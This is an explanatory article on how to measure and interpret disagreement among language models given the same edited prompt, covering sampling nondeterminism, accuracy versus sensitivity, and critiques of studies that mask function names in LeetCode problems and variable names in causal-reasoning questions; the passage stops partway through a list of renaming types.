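# Disagreement among frontier language models on the same altered prompt: measuring it, interpreting it and reporting it

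## What it means for models to disagree on an altered prompt

A large language model is a program that continues text. It replies to a prompt, which is everything the user or the user's software gives it, such as instructions, a question or code to complete. People usually compare models by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with an agreed way of marking the answers. Two models with nearly the same score can still answer the same question differently, and a small edit to the question can reveal differences that the original version did not. To study this, researchers edit a prompt in a controlled way, send the edited version to several models and count how often the results differ.

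### One problem, two function names

LeetCode, a website of programming exercises, has a short problem numbered 434. It supplies a string of text, `s`, and asks for the number of segments in it, where a segment is "a contiguous sequence of non-space characters". In other words: count the words. Doocs' *434. Number of Segments in a String*, a page from an open collection of LeetCode solutions, has the example "Hello, my name is John", for which the answer is 5, and solves the problem with one line of Python that splits the string at the spaces and counts the pieces. The programmer starts from a few lines of code with a descriptive function name:

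```python
class Solution:
    def countSegments(self, s: str) -> int:
```

Now change the name and nothing else:

```python
class Solution:
    def solved(self, s: str) -> int:
```

In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) made this replacement across 50 LeetCode problems and gave the altered prompts to six frontier models, which were among the strongest available at the time. The version with the new name is a perturbed prompt, meaning one made from an original by a controlled edit. The name `countSegments` is an anchor, a surface cue that points a model to a known task or answer. Masking means replacing an anchor with a neutral placeholder, here `solved`, and leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged. Masking seldom removes every cue. The class name `Solution` and the pattern of taking text and returning a whole number still suggest LeetCode, and Ismailov and Asanova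 list such leftover cues among the limits of their study.

A human programmer loses nothing when the name goes, because the description still contains the whole task. The name starts to matter once the description is damaged as well. Delete most of its words, and `countSegments` may be enough for a model that met the problem in training to rebuild the rest. With `solved` in its place, the model has to fill the gap from somewhere else, and different models may fill it differently. What each one fills in is a hidden task assumption: something a model takes for granted about the task that the prompt does not state. ("Assumption" is a convenience here. It describes a regularity in what the model produces and need not imply anything like a belief.)

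Even a fairly complete prompt leaves room for hidden assumptions, such as whether a tab counts as a space. LeetCode's page excludes tabs from the input in its list of constraints, but Ismailov and Asanova removed the constraints from their prompts so that later edits could not contradict them. Doocs offers two Python solutions that treat tabs differently. One splits at any whitespace character, including tabs, and would count two segments in "a", tab, "b". The other looks only for ordinary spaces and would count one. Both are correct under LeetCode's constraints.

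In the same study, Ismailov and Asanova replaced the word "characters" in problem 434 with a series of technical nouns, ending with "morphemes", the smallest meaningful units of a language. Nobody can say with confidence what a contiguous sequence of non-space morphemes is. A program might treat the noun as a mistake and split at the spaces as before, or it might try to cut "segments" into "segment" and "s". All six models split at the spaces, so they agreed on a point the prompt had left unclear.

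Comparing models on many prompts requires an answer key, a standard for deciding whether an output is right. For programming problems, this is usually a test suite, a set of inputs with the outputs a correct program should return. Two models disagree on a prompt when one's program passes the tests and the other's fails. The tab example shows that this measure is coarse, since two programs can rest on different assumptions and both pass. Two models that understand a task the same way can also get different results if one makes a coding mistake, and some differences are due to chance.

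### Why one model can answer the same prompt differently

Luck comes in because of how these models write. A model builds its reply one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a score for every token it could write next. The software converts the scores into probabilities and then, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes it, makes a weighted random choice. This is sampling. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the weights favour the front-runner. If token *i* has score zᵢ and the temperature is T, its probability is

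pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T),

where the sum runs over all the candidates. Take a case with only two candidates, which have probabilities of 80 and 20 percent at a temperature of 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.7 makes them roughly 88 and 12. Raising it to 2 makes them 67 and 33. As the temperature approaches 0, the leading token wins every time. NYU's *Effect of Temperature* illustrates the range with an unfinished sentence about the sun shining and the sky: at a low setting the likely ending is "blue", while at 2.0 the endings can include "a really peculiar shade of chartreuse today".

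The model computes each token from the text so far, including the tokens it has already generated, so sampling one different token early on can change the rest of the reply. If the reply is a program, that token may determine which algorithm the model uses.

A model can give different replies to the same prompt even at temperature 0. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, September 2025) sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to one open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies. All of them matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". The replies varied because of how the server batches requests. Computers round as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server handles many users' requests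 in one batch, and the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is, affects the order of the additions. When two tokens are almost tied, the rounding difference can change which one the model picks. Once Thinking Machines made the order of addition independent of the batch, all 1,000 replies were identical.

At temperature 0, output varies more for some models than for others. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found that distinct outputs made up about 24 percent of runs for GPT-4o mini and 9 percent for Llama 3.1 8B, both small and now old. At temperature 0.7, almost every run produced new text.

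Many newer models do not let users set the temperature. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that this is true of GPT-5. Anthropic's *migration guide*, for customers switching between Claude models, states that every Opus model since Claude Opus 4.7 rejects any value but the default, and that temperature 0 "never guaranteed identical outputs" on the earlier ones. Anthropic also tells users of Claude Fable 5.2 to leave the setting out. To find out how much one of these models varies by itself, users need to run it again.

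Different wording matters less than different verdicts, since a model can write the same correct program in many ways. But verdicts can also change between runs of the same model. In the GPT-5 experiment, the model wrote test cases for 43 software requirements three times. Its success rate was close to 96 percent on every run, yet only 33 of the 43 requirements got the same number of valid test cases each time.

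Repeat disagreement is how often one model gets different verdicts when the same prompt is run twice. It makes single runs hard to interpret. If a model has an even chance of passing a prompt, two runs will get different verdicts half the time, and anyone who thought the runs came from two different models would record a disagreement. Ismailov and Asanova ran each prompt once per model, at a temperature of 0.7.

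### Accuracy, sensitivity and disagreement

It is easy to slide from "this edit lowers the models' scores" to "this edit makes the models disagree". These are separate findings, and neither implies the other. Three quantities need keeping apart:

- Accuracy is the share of prompts on which a model passes. It concerns one model and one set of prompts.
- Sensitivity to an edit is how often a model's verdict changes between the original prompt and the edited one. It concerns one model and two versions of each prompt.
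- Disagreement is how often two models get different verdicts on the same version of a prompt.

A model's accuracy can stay the same even when the model is highly sensitive to rewording. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) rewrote benchmark questions without changing their meaning and tested 13 models with sampling turned off. For each question, it compared the model's result on the original wording with its most common result across all the wordings. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the small model Qwen-3 1.7B scored 16.9 percent either way, but the two results differed on 23.12 percent of questions. Some of these differences were between a wrong answer and no attempt, which the paper counts separately but which don't affect accuracy. Among the rest, the model gained as many correct answers as it lost. The accuracy of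 GPT-4o, a larger model, also stayed the same on the mathematics problems of MATH-500, while its results differed on 9.72 percent of questions.

Sensitivity to an edit and disagreement between models can each occur without the other. Two models might pass all ten problems in a programming set and then, after masking, both fail the same four. Each is sensitive to the edit on four of the ten problems, but they never disagree. Another two models might fail different problems from each other, with masking changing none of their results. Their sensitivity is zero, but they disagree both before and after the edit. Researchers therefore can't learn much about masking from disagreement on masked prompts unless they also measure disagreement on the originals.

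Accuracy puts limits on disagreement, but they are loose. Suppose that two models each score 7 out of 10 on the same ten questions, so that each fails three. Everything depends on how many failures they share:

| Questions both fail | Questions both pass | Questions only one passes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 0 | 4 | 6 |

Two models that both score 7 out of 10 can differ on zero, two, four or six questions. The number is always even because, when scores are equal, each question that only one model passes is matched by a question that only the other passes. If the models failed independently, they would differ on about four questions on average. The maximum is two questions when both models score 9 and ten when both score 5. Hard prompts therefore leave more room for disagreement than easy ones, whatever the models assume, which is one reason to distrust a disagreement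 figure reported without the scores.

Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, found the same pattern as in the example, on a larger scale, in the public records of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. Two older open models, one built on Microsoft's small Phi-3 and the other a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek, answered 3,253 and 3,239 of 5,761 questions correctly, a gap of 14. Yet on 2,158 questions, more than a third of the total, exactly one of the two was right. That works out to 1,086 questions that only the Phi model got right and 1,072 that only the DeepSeek model did. If the models' failures were independent, they would have differed on roughly 2,830 questions at these scores, so the two share a good many strengths and weaknesses.

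The same records contain a more extreme pair of models, on a task called Web of Lies that has 250 yes-or-no questions. BgGPT got all 122 questions right whose correct answer was "Yes" and none of the 128 whose correct answer was "No", while Hebrew-Gemma did the opposite. Their accuracies are close, at 49 and 51 percent, but they disagree on every question. The records show only whether each answer was right, not the answer itself, but one model probably answered "Yes" nearly every time and the other "No". If so, the models disagreed completely without any difference in how they understood the individual questions.

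### Choosing, replacing and combining models

An overall score can hide differences that matter to someone choosing between models. The Phi and DeepSeek models have similar totals, but Luo and colleagues report that the Phi model answered 92.0 percent of questions about adjective order correctly, against 56.0 percent for the DeepSeek model. On questions about geometric shapes, the Phi model scored 21.6 percent and the DeepSeek model 55.6 percent. Someone choosing a model for a drawing program should compare the scores on shapes rather than the totals.

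Replacing a model is easy and often not optional. OpenAI publishes shutdown dates for its older models (April 1, 2027 for GPT-5.1), and software that calls them needs a substitute by then. The change can take a single line. Anthropic's guide for moving from Claude Opus 4.8 to Claude Opus 5 shows one model name replaced with another, though it also lists other things to check. One difference that Anthropic documents is a good example of a changed hidden assumption. Claude Opus 4.7 reads prompts more literally than Opus 4.6 did, does not extend an instruction from one item to the next, and does not infer requests that the user never made. If a company's prompt specifies a date format for the first column of a table and relies on the model to apply it to the others, the prompt may stop working after the upgrade, with no error message and perhaps no visible change in any benchmark. Anthropic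 doesn't say how often this difference appears, so customers have to measure it on their own prompts.

A common interface can also hide differences in settings. OpenRouter is a gateway that lets customers send the same kind of request to models from many companies. According to its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, OpenRouter ignores the temperature setting for that model. Anthropic's own interface returns an error for any value but the default. A researcher who sends temperature 0 to every model under comparison through OpenRouter could easily believe that they all ran under the same conditions.

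People who combine models, by taking a majority vote or by having one model check another's work, need models that fail in different places. A second model with the same failures adds cost but no protection. Some disagreement is therefore useful, and agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) had models and human readers each pick the key fifth of a document's sentences. The median of 153 model pairs overlapped by 9.3 percentage points more than sentence position and length alone would predict, compared with 4.0 points for two human readers. On a document of typical length, where each model or reader picks 14 sentences, that is about 1.3 extra shared sentences for the models and 0.6 for the people. A second model's agreement is thus not fully independent evidence, at least on tasks like this one, where models lean the same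 way for reasons that readers don't share.

Ismailov and Asanova reported that their six models disagreed on pass or fail in 30 to 40 percent of cases once the anchors were gone, and they took this to reveal "heterogeneous task assumptions". This is the claim that most needs testing, and it raises three questions. The first is how large the disagreement is after allowing for each model's variation from run to run and for the differences that the pass rates alone would produce. The second is whether it comes from different assumptions about the task, different rules of thumb for getting from a cue to an answer, or ordinary mistakes. The third is how a model comparison should report it so that someone choosing or replacing a model can act on the number.

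## The 2025 study: programming problems with the function name hidden

Ismailov and Asanova released their study in July 2025. They mainly studied whether models can distinguish edits that should change the answer from edits that should not, but they also counted disagreements between models. The design suits the main question better than the count.

### How the experiment worked

The 50 problems are a random sample of the 2,869 that Xia, Shen and colleagues (2025) collected in *LeetCodeDataset*. Ismailov and Asanova cut the worked examples and constraints from each description. They then edited what remained, up to ten times in a row, adding each edit to the ones before. They used three kinds of edit:

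- Progressive deletion removes about a tenth of the text at each step.
- Jargon substitution replaces an ordinary word with an obscure technical one.
- A word swap changes a word that the task hinges on, such as "max" to "min". Ismailov and Asanova call this a lexical flip.

Each kind of edit came in two versions, one with the original function name and one with `solved` in its place.

The panel had two entries from each of three companies: GPT-4.1 and o4-mini-high from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4 with and without extended thinking from Anthropic, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google. One entry in each pair was a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before its answer. Reasoning models cost more to run, so Ismailov and Asanova gave them only the masked jargon and word-swap prompts. The three ordinary models produced 3,000 programs each and the three reasoning models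 951 each, for a total of 11,853.

Ismailov and Asanova ran every program on the tests for the original problem, so a pass means the model solved the old problem. After a deletion, this is an achievement, because the model has rebuilt the task from what was left, but after a swap from "max" to "min", it means the model ignored the edit. Ismailov and Asanova treat a failure after a swap as a sign that the model adapted, and report that 54 percent of programs reacted to a word swap. This interpretation is too generous, because the models also failed 8 to 15 percent of the problems before any edit, and a program that crashes fails the old tests just as one that solves the new task does.

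Xia and colleagues made the tests, although Ismailov and Asanova describe them as LeetCode's own. A language model wrote the inputs, more than 100 per problem on average, and a verified solution produced the expected outputs. Xia and colleagues warn that some wrong programs may still pass.

### The pass rates

The table gives the published rates in percent and the number of models that answered each kind of prompt. The unanimity rate is the share of prompts on which the models either all passed or all failed.

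| Edit | Function name | Models | Pass rate | Unanimity rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | shown | 3 | 85 | 81 |
| Deletion | masked | 3 | 65 | 67 |
| Jargon | shown | 3 | 56 | 61 |
| Jargon | masked | 6 | 46 | 63 |
| Word swap | shown | 3 | 46 | 62 |
| Word swap | masked | 6 | 34 | 67 |

Masking lowered the pass rate by 20 points for deletion, 10 for jargon and 12 for word swaps. Ismailov and Asanova report this result carelessly. They give the range as 15 to 21 points in one place and 10 to 21 in another, and they once write that pass rates rise on masked prompts, which contradicts all their figures.

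The first piece of jargon lowered the rate at which models returned the old solution by 25 to 35 points, after which the rate levelled off at around 50 percent. The prompts that had drifted furthest from the original meaning were the most likely to get the old solution. Word swaps kept lowering the rate, to below 30 percent for most of the ordinary models by the tenth step. The reasoning models' rate was 4 points higher than the ordinary models' on jargon, with no significant difference on word swaps.

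It is unclear how much text the last deletions left. Ismailov and Asanova write in their abstract that each step deletes 10 percent of the words, but in their methods section it is 10 percent of the *remaining* tokens. Removing 90 percent of the prompt would take nine steps on the first description and 22 on the second, where ten steps leave about 35 percent (0.9¹⁰). The difference affects their headline result, that models still passed 85 percent of the time with 90 percent of the prompt gone. The step-by-step results fit the first description better. With the name masked, pass rates fell slowly for seven steps and collapsed only after at least 80 percent of the words had gone, which the second method would not reach in ten steps. Even if the first description is right, 85 percent is doubtful as the pass rate after the last deletions, because Ismailov and Asanova also give it as the average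 for all the deletion prompts that kept the name.

Models had rebuilt familiar exercises from partial prompts before the 2025 study. *Codex Hacks HackerRank* (2022) tested Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, on problems from another exercise site. In 88 problems, the first sentence did not state the goal, yet Codex produced a full solution from that sentence alone for 33 of them. Codex also failed 17 of 20 altered problems, often by returning the solution to the original problem. In one, it added a set of numbers when the prompt asked for their product.

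### From characters to phonemes

Ismailov and Asanova work through one example in detail, the word-counting problem 434. The jargon edits changed "characters" to "scalars", then "glyphs", "graphemes", "phonemes" and finally "morphemes". A scalar is a number that the Unicode standard assigns to a character, a glyph is a drawn shape, a grapheme is a unit of writing and a phoneme is a unit of sound.

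The phoneme version, for example, asks for the number of contiguous sequences of non-space phonemes. All six models split at the spaces as usual and passed the original tests. Ismailov and Asanova interpret all six passes as failures to adapt.

A string contains letters, not sounds, so a programmer who took "phonemes" literally could look up how each word is pronounced. Spaces would still separate one run of phonemes from the next, and the answer for "Hello, my name is John" would still be 5. It would also be 5 with "scalars", "glyphs" or "graphemes". For this problem, the old solution is therefore at least defensible and probably right, although Ismailov and Asanova hold that such terms should rule it out. One reasoning model's notes contained the phrase "characters (morphemes)", as if the new noun just explained the old one.

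The verdicts can't show why all six programs came out the same despite the odd noun.

The written reasoning isn't much help either. Ismailov and Asanova measured how much each reasoning model's explanation differed from its explanation of the unedited problem, on a scale where 0 means identical text and anything above about 0.30 sounds noticeably different. Masking the name alone, before any jargon was added, produced a median difference of 0.24. More than half of the explanations that differed by 0.30 or more still came with a program that passed the old tests. Ismailov and Asanova take this as evidence that the explanations read as if the task had changed while the programs reuse the old algorithm. They did not measure how much two explanations of the *same* prompt differ at a temperature of 0.7, so part of the difference is presumably ordinary variation.

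### Agreement with the name shown and masked

The claim that models disagree in 30 to 40 percent of cases matches the masked rows of the table. Subtracting their unanimity rates from 100 gives 33 percent for deletion, 37 for jargon and 33 for word swaps. These percentages include every prompt on which at least one of the six models differed from the others.

The same subtraction for prompts that kept the name gives 19, 39 and 38 percent. When the name was hidden, disagreement rose only for deletion and fell slightly for jargon and word swaps. Ismailov and Asanova write that the models disagree at this rate "once anchor cues disappear", but on jargon and word swaps the models already disagreed about as often when the prompt included the function name.

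The comparison is also uneven, because three models answered the prompts that kept the name, while six answered the masked jargon and word-swap prompts. Adding models to a panel cannot raise its rate of unanimous agreement. The three ordinary models must therefore have agreed on at least 63 percent of the masked jargon prompts and 67 percent of the masked word swaps, against 61 and 62 percent with the name shown. If masking changed how often these three models agreed on those edits, it made them agree more often.

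The study tested deletion of the function name on the same three models throughout, although the caption of the agreement chart refers to all six. It therefore can't show that removing the name makes the six models disagree more, because not all six answered the prompts that kept the name.

Only the rise for deletion, from 19 to 33 percent, still supports the claim. Models may have filled the gap in different ways, since most of the description was gone and the function name was the best clue left. But the fall in the pass rate from 85 to 65 percent could also explain the rise, because lower scores leave more room for disagreement whatever the models assumed.

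Ismailov and Asanova also understate the uncertainty in their confidence intervals, because they treat each problem at each step as a separate observation. The sixth version of a problem may differ from the fifth by a single word, so the verdicts on the two are likely to be alike. If the 429 masked word-swap prompts were independent, the margin of error on 67 percent would be about 4 points either way. If only the 50 problems were independent, it would be about 13 points. The true margin lies somewhere between, so the falls in disagreement of 2 and 5 points could easily be noise. The 14-point rise for deletion is less likely to be noise, but it too comes from only 50 problems.

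### The pooled figures

The study's agreement rates are lowest when the two versions of each prompt, with and without the function name, are pooled. A prompt then counts as unanimous only if it gets the same verdict from every ordinary model on both versions and from any reasoning models tested on the masked version. The unanimity rate is 20 percent for deletion, 29 percent for jargon and 39 percent for word swaps.

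If three models all pass a problem with the name shown and all fail it with the name masked, the pooled measure counts this as a lack of agreement, although the models never disagree with one another. The measure mixes sensitivity to the edit with disagreement between models, and readers cannot separate the two using the published figures. Ismailov and Asanova acknowledge this, and for jargon they attribute the drop mainly to models changing their own verdicts. The pooled rates are therefore poor evidence that different models make different assumptions.

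The 20 percent figure for deletion is also hard to reconcile with the other figures. If the models were unanimous on 81 percent of prompts with the name and 67 percent without it, they were unanimous on both versions of at least 48 percent (81 + 67 − 100). Pooled unanimity could be as low as 20 percent only if all three models switched verdict together on at least 28 percent of prompts.

The published pass rates, if they are averages, barely allow that. With the name masked, 35 percent of the verdicts were failures. The panel split on 33 percent of prompts, and at least one in three verdicts on each of those was a failure, so split prompts account for at least 11 of the 35 percentage points. All three models can therefore have failed together on at most 24 percent of masked prompts. To reach the 28 percent, all three must have failed *with* the name and passed without it on at least another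 4 percent. There could also be almost no prompts that all three models failed both times. This is arithmetically possible, but a calculation error, or a different definition from the one in the text, seems more likely.

### What the verdicts miss

Two failures count as agreement even if the programs have nothing in common. One model might find the minimum as asked, another might misread the new instruction and a third might produce code that doesn't run, and the study would record perfect agreement because all three failed. The pass rate on masked word swaps is only 34 percent, so more than half of the unanimous verdicts there must be unanimous failures. If models make different assumptions about an edited task, many of the differences would be in these failed programs, but Ismailov and Asanova do not report what the programs did.

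Other disagreements in the count may be due to chance. Ismailov and Asanova say they took a single answer per prompt to minimise sampling noise, but this only leaves the noise unmeasured.

The edits are uneven. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the jargon and word-swap versions, although it was also on the panel. It was told to act as a professor setting a tricky exam and to change exactly one word so that the new question "will not pass the same test cases". The word-swap instructions are the jargon instructions without the demand for obscure technical concepts. They don't mention opposites or quantities, so some of the "flips" may not reverse anything. Ismailov and Asanova concede that some edited questions may be compatible with the old tests, in which case a pass would be correct. Some swaps also undid earlier ones, which ended the series for that problem, so each ordinary model answered only 429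 word-swap prompts in each version, compared with 549 for deletion.

Masked prompts also kept other traces of LeetCode, such as the class name, and the models had to return Python. Asking for the rest is the sensible reply when nine-tenths of a description is missing, but it would have counted as a failure.

### Evidence from later models

Newer models have replaced all six. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving generated code, notes that the leading companies now release new flagships every few months. It lists models from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 4. Nobody appears to have repeated the LeetCode study on 2026 models, but several groups have tested the effect of names in other ways.

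The nearest test is by Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*. It separated the effect of renaming a function from that of rewording its description, using HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 95.7 percent of the original problems, 96.3 percent when only the description became vaguer, and 89.0 percent when the function name became vaguer too. GPT-5-mini went from 96.3 to 90.9 and then to 89.0. Claude's drop came from the renaming, while most of GPT-5-mini's came from the rewording. This is better evidence than the LeetCode verdicts that models rely on different cues. It is still thin, because Claude's drop amounts to a net 12 problems and each model answered each prompt only once. The equal final scores also don't show whether the two models failed the same problems.

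Akli and colleagues ran a second test on 1,055 longer problems from LiveCodeBench, leaving in the examples, constraints and input formats. Using vaguer words and names together lowered the average score of their ten models by only 0.2 points. But Claude Sonnet 4 failed 64 problems it had previously solved and solved 52 it had previously failed. Ismailov and Asanova had removed the examples and constraints, which might have made up for a missing name. Masking might well have less effect on complete LeetCode problems.

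Names also affect how well models read existing code. *When Names Disappear* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) asked models to summarise programs with the names visible and then hidden. With the names visible, GPT-4o scored 87.3 out of 100 and DeepSeek V3 scored 87.7. With the names hidden, GPT-4o fell to 58.7 and DeepSeek V3 to 76.7. GPT-4o graded all the summaries, including its own, but 18 points is a large gap between two models that had scored almost the same.

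For more recent models, the effect depends heavily on the puzzles used. *Reveree* (2026) tested models on security puzzles that require working out what an unfamiliar program does. On one collection, renaming the puzzles lowered the success rate by 7.7 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 30.0 points for GPT-5. On another, no model lost more than 5 points. The test included only puzzles that the model had already solved, so the model's score could only fall, and some of the loss may be chance.

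The grader itself can also cause a drop in measured correctness. *ALIAS* (2026) renamed the terms in tasks that call for a specification in TLA+, a formal language for describing how systems behave, and the grader required particular names. On tasks that did not state those names, correctness fell from 11.3 percent to zero, because the renamed versions required random names that no model could guess. On tasks that stated them all, correctness fell from 68.5 to 61.2 percent, which is within the margin of error.

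Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *A Jagged Frontier*, took the most care to account for chance. They had four models, including Claude Opus 4.5, repair software whose code they had rewritten without changing its behaviour, sometimes by renaming variables. Each model made 20 attempts at the original version of a task and 20 at rewritten versions. Average success fell by at most 6.7 points. The fall was statistically significant in 6 of 16 combinations of model, benchmark and scaffold (the software that lets a model run commands and edit files). The scaffold also affected which model was most robust. On one benchmark, Qwen 3.6-27B was among the most robust of the four with one scaffold and the least robust with the other.

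## Choosing the edit and deciding what counts as a correct answer

Ismailov and Asanova used the original tests for all their edits, but one set of tests can't suit every kind of edit. How an edit changes the task determines whether the edited prompt still has a right answer, and therefore what disagreement between models means.

### Four kinds of edit

| The edit | Example | Right answer | If two models agree | If they disagree |
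|---|---|---|---|---|
| keeps the meaning | rename a variable throughout a program and ask what the program prints | the old one | both are right, or both made the same mistake | at least one is wrong |
| changes the meaning | "largest" becomes "smallest" | a new one | both followed the edit, or both missed it | at least one is wrong |
| removes information | delete the rule for breaking ties | several | they filled the gap in the same way | they filled it differently, and both answers may be fine |
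| leaves the meaning unclear | "characters" becomes "phonemes" | none that people would agree on | they settled on the same reading | they settled on different readings |

Only the first two kinds of edit have a single right answer. When an edit removes information, the answer key can list acceptable answers or record which one each model chose, but pass/fail grading would mark some reasonable answers wrong. When the meaning is unclear, the best reply may be to ask what the user meant.

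Kunievsky and Evans (2025), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, turn the first two rows into a definition. Let τ(p) be the purpose behind a prompt p, and π(· | p) the probabilities of a model's possible answers to it. A model understands what users want if, for any two prompts p and q,

π(· | p) = π(· | q) when τ(p) = τ(q), and π(· | p) ≠ π(· | q) when τ(p) ≠ τ(q).

Because the definition compares probabilities, it allows for a model whose answers vary from run to run. It doesn't require the answers to be correct, so two models could both satisfy it and still disagree on every prompt. A comparison between models therefore also needs an answer key.

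When an edit changes the meaning of a prompt, someone has to work out the new answer. *RE-IMAGINE* (Xu, Lawrence and colleagues, 2025) automates this for school mathematics. The method starts with a word problem and a short Python program that solves it. It changes the program, has GPT-4o describe the change in words, adds the description to the problem and runs the changed program to get the new answer. Suppose a farmer has 16 eggs, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest at $2 each, which makes $18. If the edit adds "Assume she bakes with 6", the changed program returns $14. A model that answers $18 has probably ignored the edit, while one that answers $15 has made some other mistake.

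### Caliper: replacing the names in causal questions

The clearest recent example of an edit meant to keep the meaning is a masking procedure for questions about cause and effect. Yu and Zhou (2026) used it in *Caliper* to test whether models answer such questions from the numbers supplied or from what they already associate with words like "smoking" and "cancer". They mainly used CLadder, a collection of about 10,000 yes-or-no questions whose answers follow from a causal diagram and a set of probabilities. One question gives the chance that an alarm rings for people who drink coffee (66 percent) and for people who don't (42 percent), then asks whether drinking coffee makes the alarm more likely to ring.

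The procedure has five steps:

1. Look up the question's variables in CLadder's records, for example "smoking", "tar deposit" and "cancer", and keep those that occur in the text.
2. Number them in order of first appearance, as X₁, X₂ and so on.
3. Add plurals and similar word forms to the list, so that "wife" and "wives" get the same placeholder.
4. Sort the list from longest to shortest, so that the program replaces "tar deposit" before it looks for any shorter name inside it.
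5. Replace every whole-word match, ignoring capitals, and leave the numbers, the connecting words and the correct answer as they were.

Yu and Zhou then subtract a model's accuracy on the masked questions from its accuracy on the originals. They also mask two sets of multiple-choice questions: CRASS, which asks what would have happened if events had gone differently, and e-CARE, which covers everyday causes and effects. Neither set comes with a list of variables, so the program replaces every noun and proper name in the question and all the answer options.

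The table gives average accuracy in percent before and after masking. The CLadder figures cover only questions about interventions, which concern what happens if somebody changes one of the variables.

| Questions | Small models | Drop | Nine larger models | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLadder, interventions | 61.8 to 54.2 | 7.6 | 64.2 to 57.5 | 6.7 |
| CRASS | 74.8 to 47.8 | 27.0 | 91.6 to 62.0 | 29.6 |
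| e-CARE | 68.3 to 57.2 | 11.1 | 81.1 to 63.0 | 18.1 |

The CRASS and e-CARE averages leave out one of the five small models because it gave the same answer every time. On CLadder questions that only require reading off a statistical association, the small models' average score did not drop.

Among the larger models, the change in CLadder accuracy after masking ranged from a gain of 0.8 points for Hermes-3-405B (66.0 to 66.8 percent) to a loss of 10.2 points for DeepSeek-V3 (65.0 to 54.8 percent). Although these two scored almost the same on the original questions, they must have disagreed on at least 12 percent of the masked ones.

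The eight models other than Hermes lost between 5.0 and 10.2 points, which is roughly the scatter to expect if masking affected them all equally. Each model answered 500 questions of this type, and if masking changed the verdict on a quarter of them, each drop would have a margin of error of about 4 points either way. Hermes stands out, but it lost 33.2 points on CRASS, so it isn't generally immune to masking. Yu and Zhou suspect that its unusual fine-tuning interacts with the yes-or-no format.

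Structured instructions narrowed the small models' drop in accuracy from 7.0 to 3.8 points, mostly because accuracy on the original questions fell from 62.6 to 57.2 percent. A smaller drop therefore doesn't always mean a model is more robust, and anyone who reports one should give the scores on both the original and the altered questions.

### Do the masked questions still contain the answer?

Yu and Zhou argue that any loss of accuracy must come from the lost words, because the causal task is unchanged. They tested this with another part of CLadder, where the variables are already invented words such as "zory" and "gwet". Replacing one meaningless name with another should not lower accuracy, and the five small models' accuracy changed by at most 2 points, and by almost nothing on average.

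This is the right control, but it had little chance of failing. One of the five models answered "no" to every question, another answered "yes" to 92 percent, and the remaining three scored near chance. A model that is guessing has no accuracy to lose, so the result would have looked much the same even if the placeholders themselves were harmful. The control did not include the larger models.

Better evidence comes from models that can answer these questions. Vamosi (2025), in *CRAwDAD*, ran two open reasoning models on all of CLadder, with a prompt that laid out the steps of a causal analysis. Before the two models exchanged anything, Qwen3-32B scored 85.0 percent on questions with ordinary words and 83.1 percent on those with invented ones. A 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 77.6 and 77.2 percent. Both models therefore scored less than 2 points lower with invented words.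 Yu and Zhou, by contrast, mostly scored a single answer word and gave models no room to reason first. When they tried the full DeepSeek-R1, its score on CLadder dropped by only 3.2 points, although about a fifth of its outputs contained no usable answer. The comparison is imperfect because Vamosi's ordinary and invented questions are different questions, and both models may have met CLadder in training. Even so, much of the effect of masking on CLadder probably depends on making models answer without reasoning first.

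The substitution itself has faults. In the masked version of the coffee question, the first two sentences still mention people who "drink coffee", but the last one reads "Will X₂ coffee increase the chance of ringing X₁?" The program recognised "drinking" as a variable but not "drink", so a model has to infer that X₂ means drinking. Yu and Zhou acknowledge the awkward grammar and doubt that it drives the results, but the broken link between the sentences seems a more serious problem.

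A second problem is that the masked prompts may not convey the causal diagram. CLadder supplies background about which variable affects which, but the examples that Yu and Zhou print contain only probabilities. If the prompts also lacked that background, masking removed information, because a reader can tell which variable causes which from "smoking", "tar deposit" and "cancer" but not from X₁, X₂ and X₃. However, Qwen2.5-14B answered 72.2 percent of the masked questions correctly after seeing five solved examples, compared with 64.0 percent of the originals without examples. The masked questions evidently contain enough information for a model to do well, if only by a shortcut such as comparing two percentages.

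The objection is much stronger on CRASS and e-CARE, because their questions supply no probabilities. An invented example in the same style is "Ana left the ice in the sun. Did the ice melt or harden?" Masking turns it into "X₁ left the X₂ in the X₃. Did the X₂ melt or harden?" Ice in the sun melts and wet clay in the sun hardens, so the masked version has no single right answer, and masking here belongs in the third row of the table of edits, not the first. Yu and Zhou found that masking more nouns turned more right answers into wrong ones. On e-CARE the rate rose from 20.9 percent with up to two nouns replaced to 36.9 percent with eight or more. They read this as reliance on familiar words, but we would also expect it if each missing noun took away part of the question. The drops of 18 and 30 points are therefore weaker evidence about reasoning than the smaller drop of 7 points on CLadder.

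### Renaming identifiers in code

Identifiers, the names that programmers give to functions and variables, suit this kind of edit better. If somebody renames a variable everywhere it occurs within a self-contained program, the program runs exactly as before. The choice of new name still matters a good deal. Besides the test with summaries, Le and colleagues had models predict what a program would output after four kinds of renaming:

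- Neutral names are placeholders such as `var1`.
- Ambiguous names are strings of characters that look alike.
- Borrowed names come from another field, such as `adrenaline_fd`.
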